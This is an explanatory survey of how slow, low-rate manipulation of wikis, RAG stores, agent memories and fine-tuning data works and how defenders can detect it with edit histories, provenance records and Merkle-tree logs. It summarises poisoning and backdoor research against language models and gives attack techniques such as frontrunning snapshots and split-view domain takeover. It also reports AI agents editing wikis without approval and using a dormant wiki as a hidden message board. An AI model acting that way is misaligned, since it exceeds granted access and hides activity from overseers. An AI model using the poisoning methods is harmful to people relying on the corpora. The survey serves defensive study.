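# Detecting slow, low-rate manipulation of continuously updated knowledge collections

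## What slow manipulation is, and which collections it can reach

A corpus is a collection of documents or records that a person or a model relies on. Examples include encyclopedias, company wikis, an AI agent's notes about its user, and the data developers use to retrain a model, all of which change daily. In slow manipulation, someone deliberately alters the claims in a corpus through many small changes over weeks or years, each plausible on its own. Most methods for catching it are borrowed from Wikipedia's defences against bad edits, the statistics of change detection, and research on the security of language models.

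In an invented example, a pharmaceutical company keeps an internal wiki with a page on the safety of a drug, Dorvexin. In January the page warns that patients with kidney disease must not take it. Over the year, a handful of accounts make forty small edits. One edit softens "must not" to "should not". Another replaces the citation of a large, old trial with one of a smaller, newer trial. An editor moves the figures on kidney injury to an appendix, remarking that the page had grown too long. Every edit comes with a sensible reason, and a colleague who saw only that edit would let it pass. By December the page recommends Dorvexin to patients with kidney disease, "with routine monitoring", and the company's chatbot, which answers staff questions from the wiki, gives the same advice.

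Vandalism is easier to catch because a single edit can reveal it, such as an insult in the first line or an empty page where the warning used to be. In a sudden flood of false documents, each one may look fine, but the volume stands out. Any administrator would notice forty new pages on Dorvexin in one night. Forty edits spread over a year come to about one every nine days, which would not stand out on a busy wiki. Real campaigns on Wikipedia have lasted for years.

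Honest error is harder to distinguish from manipulation. Mistakes tend to point in different directions because they have no purpose behind them, whereas the forty edits all push the same way. But a shared direction doesn't prove manipulation. If a new trial had really shown Dorvexin to be safe for these patients, conscientious staff might have made forty very similar edits and arrived at the same sentence. Manipulation differs from such honest updating in the editors' intention and in the truth of the claim, neither of which is visible in the wording.

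Most of the relevant AI research concerns poisoning, which means placing content in a corpus or training set to change a model's outputs or actions. Poisoning and slow manipulation only partly overlap, because a slow manipulator may care only about human readers, and most poisoning experiments plant all their texts at once. Those experiments are good evidence of how little false text it takes to affect a model, but they don't show how well small edits spread over a year would work.

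### Four kinds of corpus and who can write to them

Almost anyone can edit a public wiki such as Wikipedia, and the software keeps every version of every page. Text from Wikipedia also ends up in models' training data, but only as a small share. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in one open training corpus. The researchers were more worried about comment fields, which let strangers add text to web pages they do not own. They estimated a 0.13% chance that someone could post a comment on a random page from a large web crawl and have it survive text extraction and pass the quality filters. Over a whole crawl, that would affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies.

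A second kind of corpus is the document store behind retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents and answers from them. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the typical case as one where the operators know the sources in advance and few people have write access. An attacker can still reach the store by editing a wiki page that feeds it, uploading a file to a shared folder, or compromising a data supplier, according to *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026). *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adds that the attacker could be an insider. An agent that searches the open web lacks these restrictions on who can write, since it reads whatever users have posted.

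Agents also keep memories from one session to the next. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides these into facts about the user or the world, records of past tasks, and reusable procedures. An agent may write to its memory when a text it reads contains an instruction to do so, when its standing instructions are to save whatever seems relevant, when it condenses a long conversation, or when it turns a finished task into a procedure. In all of these cases, an outsider can affect the memory without direct access to it, by writing a web page, email or document that the agent later reads. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that such content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about their users.

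False entries in an agent's memory can also compound, because each session draws on memory and then adds to it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) writes the material that an agent recalls at the start of session $t$ as $c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$, where $\rho$ is the retrieval step, $M_{t-1}$ is the memory as the previous session left it, and $x_t$ is the user's request. A false entry from session 3 can thus shape session 4, whose record is then stored in memory too. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that some attacks in the literature achieve their effect by combining fragments that are harmless individually.

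The last kind is the fine-tuning stream, the new examples or user feedback that a developer repeatedly uses to train a model further. Staff and contractors write to it, and ordinary users do too, though less obviously. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a provider that trains on upvotes and downvotes. It found that a single user without special access could get false facts into the model with hundreds of interactions, while general test scores barely changed.

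Across these four collections, openness does not predict how easily changes can be traced. A public wiki is the most open and has the best records. An agent's memory looks private, but Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking provenance, the record of where an entry came from and who changed it.

### How a changed text reaches an answer

A document in a RAG system can reach the model's answer in a few steps. Software splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers representing the passage's meaning. The system also computes an embedding for each question $Q$ and scores every passage $T_i$ by its similarity to the question, $S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),f_T(T_i))$, where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the programs that compute the embeddings. It then adds the $k$ highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, to the model's prompt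 with the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

A false text therefore works only if the system retrieves it and the model follows it, as Zou and colleagues explain. An edit to an existing page usually meets the first condition because the system already retrieves that page. The Dorvexin page, for example, was the best match for questions about Dorvexin and kidneys in January and still is in December. As soon as the system has processed the new version, its answers change without any change to the model.

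Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training on example texts makes those texts more probable, while training on feedback makes upvoted answers more probable and downvoted ones less so. After training, the model no longer refers to the text. Correcting the wiki therefore fixes a RAG system once its store is updated, but it doesn't undo what a model has already learned from the December page.

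### Why a small volume can be enough

Earlier work on training data assumed that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of it, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of data suited to its size, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

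The same held in fine-tuning. The team taught a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the training data.

The 250 documents taught the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The model produced gibberish when its input contained a particular phrase and behaved normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) implanted harmful actions in small agents using 0.1% of the training data. In the largest model, the success rate ranged from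 10.5% to 92.7% of test prompts, depending on the trigger.

Nor does the figure carry over to beliefs. A likely reason is competition. No clean document teaches a model what should follow a nonsense trigger, whereas a false statement about a known fact has to prevail against all the true ones. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured this contest directly. For a prompt $x$ with a true answer $y^+$ and a false one $y^-$, they computed

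$$\Delta LL=\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x),$$

which is positive as long as the model favours the truth. They then trained models further on statements about a small set of facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases; at 50% false the rate was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. So here the share counts. The flips also tended to come abruptly, after long stretches in which nothing seemed to happen, which is bad news for anyone who checks only whether the answers are still right.

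Other experiments found that poisoned training text can change a model's answers, but that the effect can shrink after further training or in a different task. Graf and colleagues shifted a model's preference between two companies with poison amounting to 0.001% of its training text. Their largest model favoured the promoted company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% without poison. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, removed most of that gap, leaving 53.6% against 51.3%. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each targeted fact. When asked directly, the models chose the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game whose moves depended on the same facts, however, the rate of false choices was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than after truthful training. They also trained a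 model on real Facebook posts that blamed Australia's 2019–20 bushfires on arsonists. The posts' passages made up 1.76% of the training text, and 15 of the model's 36 answers included claims of arson arrests, against 1 of 36 after neutral training.

The amount of false text needed to instill a false belief depends on how much true text contradicts it and on what training comes later, so no fixed number like 250 applies. For a fact as obscure as the kidney risk of one company's drug, there may be very little true text to contradict a false claim.

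### Retrieval, from 2024 to 2026

A RAG store's size protects it even less, because only the few retrieved passages affect the answer. Zou and colleagues made this widely known in 2024. They added five texts per target question to a store of about 2.68 million, and the model gave the planted answer to 97% of the questions. Five texts can make up at least half of the passages in a prompt that holds ten or fewer, and *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the method works only when the planted texts retrieved outnumber the correct ones.

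Later tests support this. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured a 62% success rate for the same attack on the same question set. The rate dropped to 11% when they added more correct texts on each question to the store, and to 3% when they added even more.

Korn then tested how much the system's design matters. He ran four designs on the same language model, with 921 questions and a store of 2.68 million passages, and planted one document per question. In one condition, he engineered the document to be found and to discredit correct sources. In the other, the document stated the wrong answer in ordinary prose. The table gives the share of each system's previously correct answers that changed to the planted wrong answer.

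| Design | How it answers | Engineered text | Plain contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | Retrieves ten passages once, then answers | 81.9% | 30.7% |
| Debate | One model instance per passage; they discuss | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Agentic | Model chooses its own searches and when to stop | 43.8% | 9.4% |
| Recursive | Model writes code to work through about 2,600 passages | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The ranking is tentative. The debate system answered only 56.6% of questions correctly even without an attack, perhaps because of how Korn rebuilt it, while the others answered about 92% correctly. The recursive system received far more clean text than the others, so its lead may come from dilution of the poisoned text rather than better reasoning. Stores organised as a graph of linked facts also resisted standard poisoning until researchers designed attacks for them, according to the survey *Retrieved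 But Not Reliable* (2026).

The right-hand column is the closer match for slow manipulation, since a patient editor writes ordinary prose. Its results shouldn't be reassuring, though, because in these experiments the correct passages stay in the store and can outweigh the false one. The Dorvexin edits replace the correct passage, and if they also change the linked pages, even an agent that searches five times finds nothing to contradict them.

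### Errors and base rates

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alarm about an honest change, and a false negative is a hostile change that raises no alarm. The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of hostile changes among all changes.

Suppose the company's wiki receives 10,000 edits a year, of which the forty Dorvexin edits are hostile, a base rate of 0.4%. A filter that flags 90% of hostile edits and 1% of honest ones would catch 36 of the forty, but it would also flag about 100 honest edits, so nearly three in four alarms would be false. A 90% detection rate is also generous for edits written to look plausible. If the filter catches only one in ten, reviewers get four real alarms among roughly a hundred false ones, and they will probably clear those four as well, since each looks fine alone. Combining evidence across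 edits can help, within limits.

A defender therefore works in roughly this order. The first step is to record every change and hold new content for a while before it takes effect, because nobody can reconstruct a year of unlogged edits. The defender then scores each change, looks for links between the accounts or sources behind the changes, and tracks the claims themselves, so that a drift from "must not" to "recommended" is visible even when no single edit stands out. The next step is to add up the weak signals over time and rule out honest explanations, such as a new trial. If a model reads the corpus or trains on it, the defender also regularly checks the model's answers and training data. When an alarm goes off, the defender investigates it and, if it proves right, repairs the corpus and anything that has already learned from it. Because a year without alarms may mean only that the monitoring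 does not work, the defender also has to test the monitoring.

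## Known cases of long-running manipulation and how they came to light

Most of the well-documented cases come from Wikipedia, because anyone can read its page histories. Two lasted about ten years each. In one, a group of administrators took over a language edition, and in the other, a single editor invented a stretch of Russian history.

### Croatian Wikipedia

The editors of each of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions largely govern themselves. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators, the volunteers who can block users and delete pages, controlled the Croatian edition and slanted its history articles towards the views of the Croatian far right. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, give the article on Jasenovac as an example. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that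 ruled a Nazi puppet state in Croatia during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a "concentration and extermination camp". Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls of known deniers the same weight as historians' estimates.

Nobody has published a firm count of the accounts involved. The group was small, but it also ran sockpuppets, which are multiple accounts secretly controlled by one person. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, quotes an editor who said the leading administrator had an "army of socks". According to a summary in The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, the group used these accounts to make its policies look popular and to rig elections of new administrators.

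On most wikis, other editors object to slanted edits, and an administrator steps in if they can't resolve the dispute. On Croatian Wikipedia, the administrators supported the slant. Kharazian and colleagues heard of an editor who was blocked for hate speech after pointing out the far-right bias. Another editor saw administrators watch the list of recent changes and repeatedly delete edits on LGBT topics over points of language or style. The check on sockpuppets also failed. Wikipedia relies for this on "checkusers", who can see technical data such as the network addresses behind accounts. One of the group's leaders installed two friendly checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data.

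Editors had complained about the bias since about 2007, and newspapers had covered it since 2010, as Smallbones recounts. The complaints went to a discussion page for editors of all languages, but these discussions produced no remedy until November 2020, when one ended in a ban of the leading administrator from every project of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. The Foundation then commissioned an assessment from an outside expert who spoke the language. In the assessment, published in 2021, the expert confirmed the "project capture" and called the failure of the complaints process evident. Better detection software would have changed little, because the first complaints came about thirteen years before the ban. The complainants lacked someone outside the group with the power and the will to act.

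Kharazian and colleagues asked 15 people, including editors of both editions and volunteers who work across all of Wikipedia, why this happened to the Croatian edition and not to the Serbian one, which has a similar language, age and readership. In its early years, Serbian Wikipedia made anyone who kept editing for a month an administrator and let them appoint other administrators after two months, which led to a politically mixed leadership. On Croatian Wikipedia, one man was for a time practically the only active user with the right to appoint administrators. The Serbian edition also had rules for removing administrators, and it limited voting in administrator elections to accounts that had been active for at least three months, which makes it harder to pack a vote with new sockpuppets.

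This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two cases and on the memories of people who knew how both had turned out. Later events have also made the Serbian edition look less healthy. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that the Foundation banned at least six of the edition's most active editors on 30 March 2026, three of them administrators. The Foundation gave no reasons, and an experienced editor told the newspaper that the six did not seem to act as a group. Still, two Serbian magazines had raised concerns about political bias in the edition in 2024 and 2025, and the 2021 assessment had found it susceptible to nationalist bias. By April 2026 the edition had 11 active administrators for more than 713,000 articles. A sister corpus may therefore not be a clean standard of comparison.

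Capture defeats most of the detection methods researchers have built for Wikipedia, because they look for suspicious edits and editors. Cyber Security News reports a concern that troublemakers could learn from the Croatian case that they can change a project's content without raising many alerts by taking the project over. Editors have described similar problems on the Azerbaijani, Chechen and Hindi editions. In a company, the equivalent would be a manipulator who approves other people's edits. If the owner of the Dorvexin page is behind the changes, requiring the owner to review every edit gives no protection, and neither does a log the owner can alter.

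### The invented history of medieval Russia

Between 2012 and 2022, a Chinese Wikipedia editor with the user name Zhemao wrote more than 200 linked articles on Russian history, mostly about the Middle Ages, and made up much of their content. She could not read Russian, so she worked from machine translations and filled the gaps with her imagination. She usually started from real people and places. For example, she described the soil, refining methods and social history of an invented silver mine in the real town of Kashin. When she invented a detail in one article, she wrote others to support it.

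Zhemao used her main account and at least four sockpuppets, which backed her up in discussions. One posed as a doctoral student at Peking University. Another had an editing history going back to 2010, but she took control of it only in 2019, so a minimum account age would not have stopped it. She herself claimed a doctorate from Moscow State University.

Zhemao's articles passed the usual checks because they had plenty of references. Editors checked that articles cited sources and did not copy them, but they rarely opened an obscure source to see whether it supported the text. Zhemao cited Sergey Solovyov's *History of Russia from the Earliest Times*, a real work in 29 volumes, in a Chinese translation that nobody has published. One of her articles, on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people, became a "featured article", the label a Wikipedia edition gives its best work, and other editors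 translated it into English, Arabic and Russian. In early 2022 a veteran editor gave her an award.

A few months later, a novelist called Yifan came across the article on the silver mine while researching a book. Its detail intrigued him, and he looked for more information. Russian Wikipedia had much shorter articles on the same subjects, or none. An article cited as a source on medieval mining was about modern, automated mines. Yifan asked Russian speakers for help, and they found references to pages and editions that did not exist. He published his findings online in June 2022. Zhemao apologised the same month, and volunteers blocked her accounts, deleted most of the articles and began reviewing her edits to more than 300 pages.

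Zhemao mostly created new pages, whereas the Dorvexin editors rewrite an old one, and she seems to have had no cause to promote. Her case matters here because she also wrote related articles that fitted the story, so anyone who doubted the mine and looked it up elsewhere in Chinese Wikipedia would find apparent confirmation. If a model retrieved ten passages from such a corpus, they would appear to support each other in the same way. Several documents count as independent support only if different people wrote them from different sources.

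Other language editions publicly contradicted both the Croatian and the Chinese articles for years, so routinely comparing editions could have exposed the problem early. It would also have flagged many differences that had nothing to do with manipulation. Kharazian and colleagues cite a comparison of articles on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre in which each edition described the events differently. The Dutch article, for instance, covered the "fall" of the town, while the English one covered the "massacre" that followed. A mismatch between editions is a reason to check the sources, which requires a person who can read them.

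### How long ordinary hoaxes survive

Zhemao's articles were unusually successful. The standard reference on hoaxes in general is a 2016 study by Kumar, West and Leskovec of about 20,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as hoaxes. According to the summary in *The Web of False Information* (2018), editors caught most of the hoaxes quickly, and these had little impact, but a small portion survived for a long time, and many other websites referred to them.

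Hoaxes that survived differed in structure and content from those that failed. Kumar and colleagues counted a hoax as successful if it went undetected for at least a month. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) reports that their median successful hoax had 134 words of plain text, nearly twice as many as a legitimate article. In the 2023 study's own smaller sample, most hoaxes were about as long as comparable real articles or slightly shorter, and they had fewer links to pages outside Wikipedia. The two samples came from different sources, as Wikipedia's routine patrol of new pages had caught the 2016 hoaxes, so length looks like an unreliable sign. Missing references may be a better one, but they would not have exposed Zhemao's long and heavily referenced articles.

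Kumar and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell hoaxes from real articles. It was right 92% of the time, and in a comparison with human judges it beat them by about 20 percentage points. People may judge an article by whether it looks like a proper encyclopedia entry, and a careful hoaxer imitates that look. A program can also use features that readers tend to ignore, such as the article's links and the record of the account that created it.

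Hoaxes are rare, so even a classifier with 92% accuracy would raise many false alarms. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) has a more realistic mix of 311 proven hoaxes and 30,000 real articles on similar subjects. A classifier that misclassified 8% of each group would catch about 286 hoaxes but also flag 2,400 real articles, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. Slow manipulation is even harder to detect. The Dorvexin page is a real article with a long history, many references and many links from other pages. It keeps all of these while its advice changes, so they would not lead a hoax classifier to flag it in December.

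### Russian state material in chatbots and on Wikimedia Commons

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. The sites have few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that they are meant for machines. Supporters of this view call the tactic "grooming" language models, meaning flooding the web with text in the hope that models will absorb it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

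Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mainly on subjects that better sources had hardly covered. Their figures differ from NewsGuard's partly because NewsGuard included leading questions and requests to write up a false claim as if it were true. Such prompts show how a chatbot can fail, but they are less useful for estimating how often it fails ordinary users.

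Alyukov's explanation fits chatbots that search the web, since a search returns whatever exists on a subject. Neither test could show what the models had learned in training or what the network's owners intended. For a defender, a gap in good sources is a weakness whether or not anyone set out to exploit it. Such gaps are especially large for the side effects of little-known drugs.

Links to the network have also appeared in Wikipedia articles in many languages. Once someone has published a list of the network's sites, these links are fairly easy to deal with, because editors can search for every page that contains one. The network's material is harder to trace when it appears without a link.

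In July 2026 the Polish technology site Spider's Web described a related problem on Wikimedia Commons, the collection of free images and recordings that Wikipedia uses for its illustrations. The article, *Rosja zalewa Wikipedię. Potop kłamstw i dezinformacji* (2026), relies on Marcin Żabiński, who heads a Polish institute and advises the foreign ministry on disinformation. He says a search for Crimea on Commons leads largely to Russian official sources or media close to them. The results include rallies in favour of joining Russia and the signing of documents. Each picture can be genuine and correctly labelled, yet someone who saw only these would learn little about repression or Ukrainian losses.

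This is one expert's observation, with no count of the files and no record of who uploaded them or when. The article itself also mentions an innocent explanation, which is that one side may release far more material under free licences than the other, and volunteers can only upload what the licence allows. The Crimea files are therefore better evidence of an imbalance than of a campaign. To test for a campaign, an investigator would need to compare the uploads over time with the free material available from each side.

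### Edits by AI agents, found afterwards

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that AI agents had edited its wikis without permission and that it believed OpenAI had operated them. Wikipedia allows automated editing if the operator discloses it and the community approves, but nobody had asked for approval. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the Foundation found that "almost all of them were testing edits in 'sandbox' areas", practice pages that general readers do not see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation considered these potentially malicious and thought they were meant to fetch data from other sites through the tool. It found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

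This was not a slow campaign to change what people read on Wikipedia, but it is a useful example of how such activity comes to light. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that the Foundation started looking only after reports of similar behaviour on other sites. It then searched its own records and published a list of the edits it had found. Even with those records, the work was hard, and Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, quotes the Foundation's concern about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". The Foundation states its attribution only as a belief, and OpenAI did not respond when Greig asked for comment.

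Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German wiki about programming, in May and June 2026, and that nobody noticed until late August. The agents used the wiki as a message board, and independent researchers eventually found the messages. The edits averaged about 250 a day, which any administrator would spot on a wiki in regular use, but DseWiki was largely dormant and open to edits from anyone (Fortune, 2026). A manipulator can thus avoid notice by editing slowly in a busy corpus or at almost any speed in an abandoned one, and many company document stores contain a lot of abandoned pages.

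### The cases nobody has found

The people who first reported the manipulation in these cases usually came from outside the normal review of edits, and included a novelist, journalists and independent researchers. They often compared the corpus with something the manipulator did not control, such as a Russian book or another language edition. Volunteers then used the page histories to find the manipulator's other edits.

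It would be rash to conclude that slow manipulation generally comes to light in this way, because only discovered cases are available for study. If a manipulation has a chance $q$ of being discovered in any given year, the probability that it comes to light within $t$ years is

$$P(t)=1-(1-q)^t.$$

Suppose 100 manipulations begin in the same year. Fifty are careless, with a 50% chance of discovery per year, and fifty are careful, with a 5% chance. After five years, people would have discovered about 48 of the careless ones and 11 of the careful ones. A researcher who studied these 59 cases would conclude that four in five manipulators are careless, when the true share is half. Nearly all of the 41 undiscovered cases would be careful.

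The known durations are misleading for the same reason. In this example, a careful manipulation takes 20 years on average to come to light, but none of the 11 known cases can have lasted more than five. The Croatian and Chinese cases, which lasted ten years, may therefore be long for discovered manipulations but typical of undiscovered ones. Experiments in which researchers plant errors and time their removal partly avoid this problem, because the researchers also know about the errors that nobody finds.

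The known cases also come from a biased selection of collections. Wikipedia's histories are public, so anyone can investigate them. A company that finds forty hostile edits in its wiki has little reason to announce it, and an agent's memory may have no history to investigate. The known cases may also make comparison with outside sources look more useful than it is. Yifan could expose the silver mine because Russian sources on Kashin existed, but a fact recorded only in the corpus under attack could not have been checked this way.

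## Recording every change and holding back new content

Volunteers could find Zhemao's other edits because Wikipedia keeps every version of every page. Updates to a RAG store usually replace the old passage and keep no history, as Prajapati (2026) notes in *LiveVectorLake*. If the company's wiki also kept no history, nobody could show in December that the Dorvexin page had ever warned kidney patients against taking the drug.

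### What to store

The full text of every version is the most important thing to keep. A log of edit summaries is not enough, because the manipulator writes the summaries. The record should also show when someone saved each version and when the model could first retrieve it. A wrong answer given before the model could retrieve a version must have had another cause. For each change, the record should name the account that made it and the account that approved it. For imported text, it should name the outside source and the batch, which is the group of items the system took in together.

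In a RAG system, the record has to show which passages and embeddings came from each document, so that an investigator who finds a bad page can trace them. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) labels every embedding with its own identifier, the parent passage, the document's identifier, source and version, the batch, and the version of the embedding model. The model version matters because a new model changes the embedding of every passage. Without it, a monitor that compares embeddings over time could report the upgrade as a change in the text.

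Prajapati describes a system that keeps a history while slowing searches moderately. An ordinary search takes about 65 milliseconds, compared with 40 to 50 for an index held purely in memory. The system keeps current passages in a fast index and adds every version to a cheaper archive, where earlier entries are never changed or deleted. Each passage is stored with its position in the document, a version number and the dates between which it was valid. To answer a question about 1 March, the system first selects the passages that were valid on that day and then searches among them. The company could thus put the same question about kidneys to the January and December versions of its wiki. In a small test on 100 synthetic documents with five versions each, the system answered all 20 questions about past dates correctly, and the archive took up 2.7 megabytes, compared with 1.2 for the index.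 The system labels passages as new, modified, deleted or unchanged, but has no label for moved text, so it would not record the transfer of the kidney figures to an appendix as a move.

A store that holds old versions also has to keep them separate from current ones during a search. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) asked 100 questions about software documentation that existed in several versions. Ordinary RAG mixed up the versions and got 58% right. Their system, which links each version to the next and stores the differences, got 90%. Ten of the questions concerned changes that no changelog mentioned, the closest thing in the test to a quiet edit. The system answered six of these, and the alternatives answered at most one. However, all the changes were legitimate, and the questioner had to know what to ask about.

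Searching for a known example of false text can't always replace this record-keeping, because the search can miss other false text from the same source. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports trying such a search with 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain, a feed of corrupted text for AI crawlers to collect. The feed produces new text for every request, so each fabrication the researchers had confirmed by hand appeared only once, and a search for it could find only the original. They had to rely on crawl records instead.

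*Document edit history shift*, an entry in Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator, describes Wikipedia's stored edit history as "not entirely immutable". An investigator who relies on an edit history that someone else maintains should therefore keep a copy of it, or at least a fingerprint.

### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing "must not" to "should not" in the file gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is a common choice, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. People have been able to do this with the older function MD5 for years, so MD5 can detect accidental damage but is a poor defence against someone who can prepare both files in advance. MD5 is still used, however. For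 example, the medical images behind *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) come with a list of MD5 hashes so that others can check their copies.

A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes a check that lets data through only if the written copy matches what the system read from the source. If the system misread the source, the copy still matches, so the paper recommends comparing the copy with a count taken independently at the source.

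A model can also receive different text from what a person sees in the same file. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines PDF files whose visible text differs from the text that software extracts, and reports that many extraction programs and AI services are vulnerable to them. A reviewer could approve the visible page while the model received something else, and the file's hash would still match later. It is safer to review and hash the extracted text as well.

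To sign a document digitally, the signer uses a secret key to compute a code from it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or that the signer is honest. Xu and colleagues cite a test of RAGShield, a system that checks the provenance of documents before a RAG store admits them. Against an insider with valid signing credentials, checking provenance alone worked no better than having no defence. The Dorvexin editors are staff with accounts, so all forty of their edits could carry valid signatures. Those signatures would mainly help later, by showing investigators which keys to look at.

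To protect a whole history, a system can combine hashes in a Merkle tree. Take four documents, $d_1$ to $d_4$, and let $H$ be the hash function and $\Vert$ the joining of two strings:

$$h_i=H(d_i),\qquad h_{12}=H(h_1\Vert h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\Vert h_4),\qquad R_4=H(h_{12}\Vert h_{34}).$$

The root $R_4$ depends on all four documents. Suppose $d_3$ is the January version of the Dorvexin page and someone later softens its warning to hide what it used to say. Then $h_3$, $h_{34}$ and $R_4$ all change, so anyone who wrote down the old root can detect the edit. To prove that $d_3$ belongs to the tree, the company gives an auditor only the document, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor computes $h_3$, then $h_{34}$, then the root, and compares the result with the recorded root. For a million documents, such a proof takes about 20 hashes.

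The same construction can show that a log is append-only, meaning that its operator adds entries but never alters old ones. If the company adds four more documents with the combined hash $h_{5678}$, the new root is $R_8=H(R_4\Vert h_{5678})$. An auditor who kept $R_4$ needs only $h_{5678}$ to confirm that the first four documents are still there unchanged.

All this depends on someone independent holding the old roots. If the owner of the Dorvexin page also runs the log and nobody else has a copy of $R_4$, the owner can rewrite January's text and compute a new tree. An operator could also show different trees to different people. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (2025), a paper on sharing lists of software components, suggests publishing signed roots in a public log, where people could detect such differences. A sound log would prove what the page contained each month, but it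 would accept all forty edits without flagging any.

### Datasets that change after someone has checked them

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and legally difficult. Users download the images later, sometimes after several years. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an address may by then lead to something else, for example because its domain name has lapsed and a stranger has taken it over. They call it split-view poisoning when someone exploits this deliberately. In 2022, lapsed domains accounted for 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million.

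The team then looked for signs that anyone had already done this. They compared LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022, searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. A changed image alone was very weak evidence, because about 175 million images differed by April and 183 million by August, well over 40% of the list. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious. Many still belonged to their original owners or were up for sale.

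I would read this as evidence against large-scale abuse of that dataset rather than as a clean bill of health.

 

Only embeddings of the original images had been saved, so the team counted an image as changed when the similarity between its old and new embeddings fell below 0.99. This test would miss swaps too subtle to move the embedding that far, and a malicious domain could also lie outside the sample. The researchers did have the original images for a smaller dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M. The one domain there that matched the pattern belonged to a domain trader and served advertisements.

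Wikipedia has a related weakness because developers usually train on periodic snapshots of it rather than on the live site. If the snapshot software copies a page while a bad edit is up, the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it on the site minutes later. Checking the live page after that won't reveal the problem. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for timing an edit to exploit this. They estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though they expected blocks and limits on editing speed to keep the real figure lower.

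One proposed defense against split-view poisoning is to publish a SHA-256 hash with each web address and discard every download that doesn't match. This stops substitution but also discards a lot of harmless content. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites often resize or re-encode them.

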